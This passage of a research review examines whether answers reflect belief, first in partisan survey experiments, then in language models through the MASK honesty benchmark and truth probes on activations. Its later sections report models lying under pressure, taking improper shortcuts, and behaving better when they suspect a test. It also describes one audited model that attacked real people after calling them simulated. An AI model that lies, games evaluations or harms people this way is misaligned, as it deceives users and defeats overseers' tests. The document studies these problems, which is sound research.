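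Some measures are less strict about scale. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), is a correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) explains. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect score. The concordance index also rewards answers that move together, even when their scale is wrong.

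### One fact is not two rival claims

Smolin and Wilder's questions and Yamin and colleagues' decision tests concern one yes-or-no fact per case. The Werewolf games could have supplied rival claims about which players are werewolves. In one game, two werewolves remain among seven living players, so the seven players' probabilities of being a werewolf should add up to 2. But each case included a question about only one player, so the results can't show whether they do.

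The Moon claims need two degrees of belief, one for the hoax and one for the structures. A model whose degrees of belief are coherent can still agree with both claims if it uses "agree" to mean "could well be". Suppose both degrees of belief are 0.4, the threshold for saying "agree" is one third, and β is 2 as before. The model would agree with each claim 64 percent of the time, and with both in about 41 percent of pairs of separate conversations.

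A stance towards NASA would be another quantity that raised or lowered the degrees of belief in many accusations at once. To look for it, researchers would have to estimate the degree of belief z for each accusation and check whether the values rise and fall together across models or prompts. They could not apply Yamin and colleagues' first test to the stance itself, because that test compares decisions with a known outcome, and whether NASA deserves distrust is partly a question of values.

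## Do people who give false partisan answers believe them?

In item response models, and in models with a hidden degree of belief z, an answer is a noisy report of what the respondent thinks. But people sometimes have other reasons for giving an answer. American unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, mostly under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. When a national survey asked in 1988 how unemployment had changed since 1980, over 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) take these figures from the political scientist Larry Bartels and ask whether such Democrats really held a gloomier view or just gave an answer that suited their party.

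### Cheerleading and congenial guesses

Political scientists use the term expressive responding for answers meant to signal an allegiance and, more loosely, for any answer that is more partisan than the respondent's impressions of the world. They disagree about how such answers arise.

One account is partisan cheerleading, in which a Democrat knows or suspects that unemployment fell under a Republican president but says it didn't. The other is congenial inference, in which she doesn't know the figure, remembers that the president is a Republican, and infers that jobs must be scarce. That is her honest guess, though with more effort she might have remembered that two of her friends had just found work. Prior and colleagues add that partisans may stop searching their memory once they find something that flatters their side.

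Congenial inference fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people construct survey answers on the spot. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article, notes that such answers call the usual notion of belief into question.

The difference matters outside surveys because someone who knows the true figure but gives a false one to support her party could still use the true figure when she votes, whereas someone who guesses in her party's favour will probably guess the same way when she votes.

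### Paying for correct answers

In the most common test, researchers offer some respondents, chosen at random, money for correct answers, which gives people who know the truth a reason to say it. If the gap between the parties' answers is the same with payment as without it, the answers were probably sincere.

Prior and colleagues ran two such experiments on national samples, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A correct answer earned $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 another group received no money, only an appeal in red type to answer as accurately as they could. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that wrongly favoured the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction.

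In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues measured the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers as a percentage of the answer scale. In their first experiment, correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In the second, some people could also earn money by choosing "don't know". Malka and Adelman's critical review of this research, *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), reports the following results.

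| Experiment | No payment | Payment for correct answers | Payment for correct answers and "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | 12.9 | 8.1 | |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | 9.9 | 3.8 | |
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | 11.8 | 5.3 | |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, one question on unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 | 14.4 |

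The appeal for accuracy worked as well as money in the 2008 experiment, reducing the bias to 3.4. The 2008 row covers only people whose questions didn't name the president. When the questions mentioned George W. Bush, neither money nor the appeal reduced the bias. A similar appeal made no significant difference in Bullock and colleagues' study.

In the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, people who could earn money by choosing "don't know" did so nearly half the time, and the researchers scored that choice as neutral. If both parties chose it equally often, and the people who still gave an answer were as divided as before, the scoring alone would shrink a gap of 5.8 to about 2.9, which is almost exactly what happened. The extra reduction could therefore come entirely from people withdrawing their answers. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans often recognise that they don't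 know the answer. Malka and Adelman reply that some of the people who chose "don't know" would otherwise have given a sincere best guess based on their party.

### Why a smaller gap does not prove that anyone lied

Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 60 percent chance that unemployment fell and a 30 percent chance that it rose. If a correct answer earns M dollars, saying that it rose costs her on average

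M × (0.6 − 0.3).

Suppose a survey pays $1 for a correct answer, and a respondent gives "unemployment rose" a probability 0.30 lower than the answer she thinks is most likely. Saying that unemployment rose would cost her 30 cents on average, and she will say it anyway if criticising the president is worth more to her than that. If her probabilities for the two answers were 0.46 and 0.44, the false answer would cost her only 2 cents. Payment can therefore leave some partisan cheerleading in place, especially among people who are unsure of the facts.

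Payment can also shrink the gap when nobody has lied. The money may lead the Democrat to think for longer, remember her friends' new jobs and change her estimate of the facts.

A respondent may also give the answer she expects the researcher to count as correct. This is a serious problem for claims about election fraud, where she and the researcher may not trust the same authorities. Or she may look the answer up, which Prior and colleagues tried to prevent with time limits.

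If many partisans had been hiding facts they knew, payment should have produced more correct answers. In a supplementary analysis, Bullock and colleagues found no such increase. This is evidence against widespread concealment, though someone can abandon a partisan answer without choosing the correct one.

Some experiments try to separate cheerleading from honest guessing. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood mentioned the payment only after people had read the question, so that people could form any biased guess before they had a financial reason to report it truthfully. This works for only one question, because afterwards people expect to be paid.

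Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let people choose which information to consult before answering. Paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by about a third on strongly disputed subjects, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016, but did not change which information people chose. This makes it more plausible that some had been cheerleading, or giving partisan answers they did not believe, though payment may instead have led them to weigh the same information more fairly.

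### Photographs, voting records and invented falsehoods

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) avoided the problem of honest guesses by asking about something respondents could see. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, although Trump had claimed otherwise. Malka and Adelman report that 15 percent of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of people who hadn't voted.

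That difference is hard to explain without some deliberate misreporting. But most Trump voters gave the right answer. Some of them may not have recognised the photographs, and so couldn't have known which answer favoured Trump. The gap between Trump and Clinton voters was 25 points among people with a college education and 9 points among those without one. Few political questions have an answer this visible, so researchers can't use the method widely.

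Researchers can also check people's answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe (2022) asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by post said they voted in person. Faulty memory could explain some of these answers, but it is a less likely explanation for people who had voted by post in election after election.

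R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet (2025) invented falsehoods, or "decoys", that nobody could have heard before, for an eight-round survey of the same people during and after the 2020 election season. Some decoys attacked the respondent's own party, and matching ones attacked the other. A person who endorses falsehoods to hurt opponents should claim to have heard, and to believe, more of the decoys that attack the other party.

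The rates for the two kinds tended to be similar. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share*, a summary from Northwestern's CCPP, a research centre that Nisbet directs, interprets the study as showing that people do believe such claims. However, the test may miss some cheerleading, because repeating a party leader's well-known claim can show loyalty to that leader in a way that agreeing with a newly invented decoy may not.

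### Belief in a stolen election

Adam Berinsky (2018) asked people about two well-known rumours, that the federal government was involved in the 9/11 attacks and that Obama is a Muslim. He urged them in several ways to say what they really thought, without offering money. According to Malka and Adelman, this did not change how many people gave the false answer that suited their party.

Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used several tests to check whether people who say Joe Biden won the 2020 election only because of fraud believe it. They asked some people to set their feelings aside and report what they believed to be true. Others got the same request and also read that people sometimes praise or criticise someone by choosing answers they don't believe. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant "definitely due to voter fraud", Republicans averaged 0.404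 without either prompt. The two prompts changed this by −0.005 and +0.019, and neither change was statistically significant.

Graham and Yair tested whether people endorsed the claim because the survey gave them no other way to complain about the election. They let some respondents first say how much fraud there had been, and let others first say whether electing Biden was the wrong decision. Neither opportunity made Republicans less likely to endorse the claim.

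They also ran a list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. One group saw four statements, such as "I voted in the election". A second group saw the same four plus the statement that Biden won only because of fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46, so about 28 percent of people must have agreed with the extra statement.

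Among Republicans alone, 55.0 percent agreed when asked directly, and the list method, which hides individual answers, gave an estimate of 52.7 percent. The difference is small, but its standard error was 5 points, so a fifth of those who agreed openly could still have been insincere.

Graham and Yair used bets about the future, whose payoff doesn't depend on what the researcher considers true. In November 2020, when Trump was predicting that evidence of fraud would overturn the result, 26.6 percent of Republicans said he would be president on January 21. When offered a ticket in a $100 draw that would pay only if the man they picked was president that day, 20.9 percent picked Trump. About a fifth of the predictions therefore appear to have been insincere.

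In July 2021, rumours spread that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Of the Republicans who had no money at stake, 14.9 percent predicted that he would. In a separate group choosing tickets for a $500 draw, 14.5 percent did.

The stakes were smaller than the prizes suggest. If each draw had one winner, a ticket was worth about ten cents on average, since roughly a thousand people took part in the first survey and five thousand in the second. Someone who enjoyed backing Trump might willingly give that up. The bets were also about whether Trump would return to office, and a person could believe in the fraud without expecting that. Still, the betting results match those from the honesty prompts and the list experiment, which have different weaknesses. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), also concludes that nearly everyone who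 endorsed the fraud claim seemed to believe it.

Sincere answers can still be uncertain. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the claim chose "probably due to fraud" and half "definitely". In a follow-up survey, the "definitely" group averaged 0.91 on the scale and the "probably" group averaged 0.63. Belief in Trump's earlier claim about millions of illegal votes in 2016 was much less stable. Republicans who had endorsed it with complete confidence averaged only 0.64 when researchers asked again. Some of them may have been sincere both times without having a settled belief.

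### How large is the effect overall?

Matthew Graham later reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Without treatment, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19 percent of the answer scale. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding brought it down to about 14 percent. Paying people for correct answers reduced the gap by about 6 points and asking them to be honest reduced it by about 2, while list experiments showed no reduction.

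The treatments reduced the gap by a quarter, but the share of partisan answers that are insincere could be higher, because weak treatments may leave some insincere answers unchanged, or lower, because payment may change some honest ones. The effect also varied in size between studies, and a different set of topics could give a different average.

Two experiments on the economy after Trump's 2024 election victory produced quite different results. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes one that Graham ran in April and May 2025 with more than 2,800 people. They predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, and some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer of payment and by 0.38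 with it, and chance could easily explain the drop.

People who could earn money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but their written reasons were similar to the unpaid group's. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, found the opposite for inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and a similar number in March 2025 on how much prices would rise over the next year. Among people offered no reward for accuracy, the average Democratic forecast rose from 1.72 percent before the election to 11.62 percent after Trump took office. The average Republican forecast fell from 6.02 to −2.12 percent, a prediction that prices would drop. Rewards of up to $10 for accuracy reduced the difference between the two parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70 percent.

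Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", meaning insincere answers that have no consequences for the respondent. But the same result would appear if people made a partisan guess when unpaid and thought harder when offered $10. It is also unclear why the two experiments disagree. Rholes and Wabitsch offered a larger reward than Graham. They also asked about a whole year ahead, which may have left more room for extreme answers, while Graham asked about figures that were due soon.

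### Facts as interchangeable justifications

Prior and colleagues thought their results were good for democracy, because people who withhold inconvenient facts from a survey might still use them when voting. Malka and Adelman doubt this. They argue that evidence of insincerity is weak on the most divisive subjects, and that even insincere partisans will probably act on the allegiance that made them answer as they did. In their view, partisans often use factual claims to justify a stable commitment, and when one claim becomes hard to defend, they replace it with another that supports the same side.

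Martin Bisgaard (2019) gave partisans economic news that was awkward for their side. They often accepted the news, then changed their view of whether the government was responsible. In Khanna and Sood's experiment, people who correctly read data that contradicted their views then questioned the data's credibility. Briony Swire and colleagues (2017) persuaded Trump's supporters that some of his statements were false, but the supporters continued to back him.

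Bullock and colleagues found that people's factual answers predicted their votes less well when they were paid for correct answers. Malka and Adelman take this to mean that ordinary, unpaid answers are a better guide to the allegiance behind a vote. Graham objects that people can act as if they believe something without believing it. Both points can hold, because an answer may be good evidence of a person's stance but poor evidence of what they believe about the particular fact.

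This is the closest human parallel to incompatible claims that express one stance. A president's supporter might say that the economy is growing thanks to his policies. If she is shown that it has shrunk, she might say that his predecessor caused the decline. The two claims can't both be true, but she uses each to defend the president. Someone who distrusts NASA could likewise give up the hoax claim after seeing proof of the landing and adopt the structures claim.

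The parallel is incomplete because people in these experiments switched from one claim to another, and the results don't show anyone accepting both at once. Accepting both was also rare in the research on contradictory conspiracy theories.

Graham's later reanalysis weakens one part of Malka and Adelman's case. Malka and Adelman argued that politically engaged people are the most likely both to answer expressively and to act on their allegiance, citing among other things the larger gap among college graduates in the photograph study. In the reanalysis, the treatments did not reduce bias more among educated people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the reduction was 0.058 among people with a high-school education or less and 0.043 among those with a graduate degree. Strong partisans did not clearly respond more than weak ones either.

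Shifting the blame can also be ordinary reasoning. Suppose a voter is 90 percent sure that the president is competent, and thinks a recession has a 10 percent chance of happening under a competent president and a 20 percent chance under an incompetent one. After a recession, Bayes' rule gives

P(competent) = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

She can reasonably keep supporting him and suspect that something else caused the recession. Her earlier trust in his competence is enough to explain this, without any allegiance.

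Repeated evidence could help distinguish the two explanations. If she treats the recessions as separate pieces of evidence, each further one should halve the odds she gives that the president is competent, and after four her confidence should have fallen to 36 percent. If she still supports him as firmly and has a new excuse each time, Malka and Adelman's account fits better. Their account would be less plausible if correcting people's factual errors gradually changed their loyalties or votes, or if people who gave up one convenient claim did not adopt another.

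## Can tests of human sincerity be used on a model?

Paying people for correct answers can expose insincerity only if they want the money. That is a safe assumption about survey respondents, but Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify for a language model, and that a credible offer is also difficult to make. A prompt that promises a dollar for a correct answer only adds text to the conversation, and the model may continue that text as someone who wanted a dollar would. If its answers don't change, the model may be sincere, or the promise may not motivate it. Bets about the future have the same problem.

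List experiments hide individual answers by asking respondents only how many statements on a list they agree with. This assumes that respondents would rather not be seen giving some answers. It is unclear why a model would care about being seen, and it would also have to count the statements it agrees with correctly.

Researchers can easily put an honesty appeal in a prompt, but the effect is ambiguous. Asking a person to be honest in a survey doesn't change who answers, but asking a model may change which persona answers. Suppose a model playing a Moon-landing denier is told to answer honestly and now says that the landing happened. A denier who believed the landing was a hoax would still say so when answering honestly. The denier may have admitted the truth, or the default assistant may have replaced the denier.

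Nothing carries over between separate conversations with a model, so researchers can ask it the same question with and without an incentive and see which answers change. This is a large advantage over studies of people. Asking people what they believe can influence what they do next, and a surprise offer of payment works only once, so human studies often have to compare different groups.

### The MASK benchmark

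The nearest equivalent to a human sincerity test is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a false answer. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. It counts a model's answer to a factual question without pressure as a belief, provided that the model's answers to related questions are consistent with it.

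Comparing a model's answers in different contexts separates honesty from accuracy. The American poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes "4 percent" for a client who wants good news has lied, while one that says 4 percent both times is honest but wrong.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer. The model first responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a role in which the truth is inconvenient. The researchers then ask it a direct, neutral question three times, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo (an example from Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard). If the three answers differ, the researchers conclude that the model has no belief on the matter. If they agree and the claim is yes-or-no, the model also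 answers two related questions, and the researchers reach the same conclusion if either answer doesn't fit the earlier ones. Another language model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the results. On 150 examples that people labelled by hand, the final verdicts matched the labels 86.4 percent of the time.

The consistency check is fairly strict. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would pass about 6 percent of the time, because its three direct answers would match a quarter of the time and both related answers would fit them a quarter of the time.

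But the check also removes answers that might reveal a stance. Suppose a model accepts the hoax claim under neutral prompts but also accepts, in answer to a related question, the structures that astronauts supposedly found. MASK then records that the model has no belief about the landing, so nothing it says under pressure can count as a lie. If distrust of NASA had produced both answers, the benchmark would miss it. Ren and colleagues also leave out subjective and widely debated questions, so MASK covers beliefs about checkable facts and not attitudes.

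### What the scores mean

In the original tests, the ten models with published rates lied on between 26.6 percent of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2). GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so it also credits a model for evading the question or having no consistent belief. Scale Labs puts these cases at roughly 25 to 35 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of all cases, and no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 percent. So even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than a third of the cases with both a clear belief and a clear statement were lies (26.6 / 72.6).

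Scores have since risen. On the leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the highest honesty score is 96.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 when it reasons first. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, lists 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Sonnet 4.6. These models may have become more honest, but a model could also raise its score by declining to answer more often.

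A reply that MASK counts as a lie may not be one if the model is writing for the user rather than speaking for itself. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction and role-play, but they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each reply. According to Scale Labs, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those about disinformation, ask directly for the false position. A speechwriter who drafts a false statement at a client's request may be helping to deceive the public, but she isn't telling the client anything she disbelieves. A model that writes disinformation at a user's request could be in the same position.

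GPT-4o's own reports give the benchmark's verdicts some support. After it replied to the pressure prompt, the researchers asked it whether its reply was true, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases in which it had been clearly honest or lying. This shows that the model could usually recognise the statement as false once the pressure was gone. The result doesn't settle whether the earlier persona was insincere, because the follow-up question may have brought back the default assistant.

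The same doubt applies to an honesty appeal that Ren and colleagues tested on two old Llama models. It raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points. The appeal told each model to be honest and truthful, but only after telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. Either part could have caused the improvement. An appeal that didn't change the model's assigned role would be a better test of candour.

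Ren and colleagues also tried to measure the kind of preference that payment experiments assume. They had models choose between described outcomes, some honest (such as returning a lost wallet) and some dishonest (such as falsifying a financial report). Models that valued the honest outcomes more tended to lie less, with a moderate correlation. But these preferences were inferred from the models' answers, so anyone who doubts a model's sincerity has reason to doubt them too.

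### Do models reason towards a preferred conclusion?

A partisan answer may also be a biased guess rather than a lie. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning when wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone weighs the evidence. If models reasoned this way, telling them to be accurate might reduce the bias.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American experiments on ten models, without giving them a persona, in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law and learned which party supported it. Some were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which moved their opinions towards their party's position. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law. This was meant to encourage accuracy, but it made no difference compared with the control group.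 In another experiment, politicised claims about fracking or carbon nanotubes lowered people's support for the technology, and a correction combined with an appeal for accuracy raised it again.

The models did not reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by how much support each produced, then compared the models' rankings with people's using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are identical. The highest correlation for any model in any experiment was 0.53, and many were close to zero. Adding demographic details to the prompts in the fracking and nanotube study didn't produce the human pattern either.

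Accuracy instructions had no consistent human-like effect on the models' opinions, but they did affect whether some models answered. In the energy study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave no opinion when the prompt contained no motivation, while Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt was meant to encourage party loyalty. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers for a comparison in all four studies. Missing answers can create a false effect. Suppose a model would support a law in half of its conversations and oppose it in the other half, and an accuracy instruction makes it decline to answer in half of the conversations where it would have opposed the law. Support among the remaining answers rises from 50 to 67 percent, even though no answer changed from opposition to support.

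The results show that researchers can't assume an instruction will motivate a model just because it motivates people. They don't show that models lack motives or answer sincerely. Unlike a person who expects to justify her party affiliation, a model without a persona may have no party to defend. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with assigned political identities showed something like motivated reasoning, so the effect may depend on the persona. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones.

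### Moore's paradox

To be sincere, a speaker has to say what she believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though it could be raining without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies the belief.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models understand this. The models judged whether a speaker made sense when she said "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentence didn't make them accept it more often.

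The models' answers also depended on how Robin was using the words. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, and she adds that she doesn't believe it. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it, so her comment no longer sounds odd. The worksheet setting raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't, far more than it did for an ordinary sentence.

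Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about Robin's beliefs. For each of 12 situations, they had the models rate what Robin would be likely to say. In a separate task, they gave the models Robin's words and had them rate which situations she might be in. If a model interprets her words by reasoning about her as a speaker, its two sets of ratings should match.

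The models' answers were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes it is unsafe. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe it." But when given that sentence, many accepted this as a situation in which she might have said it. With reasoning switched on, models in each of the four families accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they had ruled out in their ratings of Robin. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning texts, which suggests that they were recalling a known puzzle.

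Part of the mismatch may come from reducing the ratings to "possible" and "impossible". If Robin would make the odd remark 5 percent of the time in the skywalk situation and 1 percent of the time in each of the other 11, a listener should give the skywalk situation a probability of 5/16, or about 31 percent. A cutoff of 10 percent would rule out the remark for the speaker but allow the situation for the listener, even though the two sets of ratings are consistent with each other.

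These experiments concern Robin's assertions, and a model could misjudge them while reporting its own beliefs sincerely. People made sincere assertions long before Moore explained what is wrong with saying "p, but I don't believe p." But the results do weaken one kind of evidence, a model's confirmation that it believes what it just said. If a model has learned as a rule that "p" and "I don't believe p" don't go together, it will avoid combining them whether or not it believes p. So when a model says that the landing was faked and then answers "yes" to "Do you believe that?", the second answer may add little to the first.

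### When a model suspects a test

MASK needs a neutral prompt that shows what a model says when it has no reason to answer differently. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which may give them such a reason. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly American levels within a few months. Researchers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this may become harder. In its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

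A model can consider that a conversation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 and judged that suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

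Other experiments suggest that a model's behavior depends on what it is told a test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks that included warnings or restrictions. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially. A false description moved the rates in the opposite direction from a true one.

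A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives similar evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The model then took an improper shortcut in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The line may have had an effect because it both discloses the test and hints at its subject. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

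A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort either half of a sincerity test. In the pressure prompt, a model that recognises a test of honesty may tell the truth where it would otherwise have lied. Suppose a model lies in 5 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 40 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 90 percent of the time, it will lie in 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 percent of the test cases and score 91.5 for honesty, although it would lie to real users far more often.

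The model may answer the neutral prompt with what it expects the examiner to count as correct, as some people do in paid surveys. If it does the same under pressure, the two answers will match and MASK will count the reply as honest, even if the model would tell an ordinary user something else. This risk is probably smaller for a question that ordinary users also ask, such as whether people have walked on the Moon, than for a request to rate one's trust in NASA from 1 to 5.

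Even an undistorted answer to a direct question may not reflect the view that guides a model's actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. During the recreated tasks, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. MASK's method would treat the direct answer as the model's belief. But the model may have come to a different view during the task, or it may have been making excuses for what it was going to do anyway.

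One possible fix is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes using real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave in them. A researcher could place the neutral question in such a conversation. But real users also reveal their opinions, and models adapt to those too, so the researcher would have to repeat the question across conversations with many different users.

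## What do a model's internal activations show about what it takes to be true?

MASK compares two things a model says, and a model that adapts to either prompt can distort the comparison. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If those numbers differ between true and false statements, they might show that a model that agrees with the Moon hoax claim still treats it as false.

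### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each one. Each of these lists is a vector, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

To build a linear probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer. They usually take the last token, because in models that process text from left to right only its activations can reflect the whole statement. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. A common version turns the sum into a probability:

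p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The language model stays the same throughout. Finally, the researchers score statements they left out of the fitting.

A mass-mean probe is simpler still. As *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) explains, it consists of a single direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Suppose a model had only two numbers per statement:

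| Statement | True? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −1 | −1 |
| Cairo is in Peru | No | −1 | −3 |

The true statements average (1, 2) and the false ones (−1, −2). The difference is (2, 4), so the score is twice the first number plus four times the second, with a cutoff of 0 halfway between the averages. If "Lima is in Peru" gives (0.5, 1.5), its score is 7 and the probe correctly classifies it as true. But a probe that used only the first number, or only the second, would also get all four statements right, so we can't tell from these statements which number is related to truth in general.

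### Finding a truth direction without labels

Researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes one text that answers "yes" (x+) and one that answers "no" (x−). One of the two must be true and the other false. They also differ in their last word, so the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. They then look for the weights that minimise the average of

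[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition without distinguishing anything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one probability is close to 0.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
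| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of these sets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time after a correction for favouring one label, and a probe fitted with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

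When researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the model's activations, rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations apparently still contained the right answer in many cases where the output was wrong. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

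The formula doesn't determine whether 1 means "true" or "false". A probe that gave every true text 0 and every false text 1 would have the same loss as a perfect one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a probe that had found nothing would still score at least 50 percent.

CCS also can't provide neutral evidence that a model is coherent, because it selects the direction along which claims and their negations look most like opposites. When each text has many more activations than there are texts, some direction will nearly always make them look like opposites, whatever the model represents. Checking the direction on new pairs is a better test, but passing it still shows only that some feature reverses between the two texts. A fairer test would be to fit a probe on ordinary labelled statements and then see how it scores their negations, since the fitting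 wouldn't favour a coherent result.

### Negated statements and irrelevant features

In *Still no lie detector for language models*, first circulated in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) trained probes on an early Llama model's activations for statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of the six did worse than guessing. Adding several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data didn't help much with negated scientific facts.

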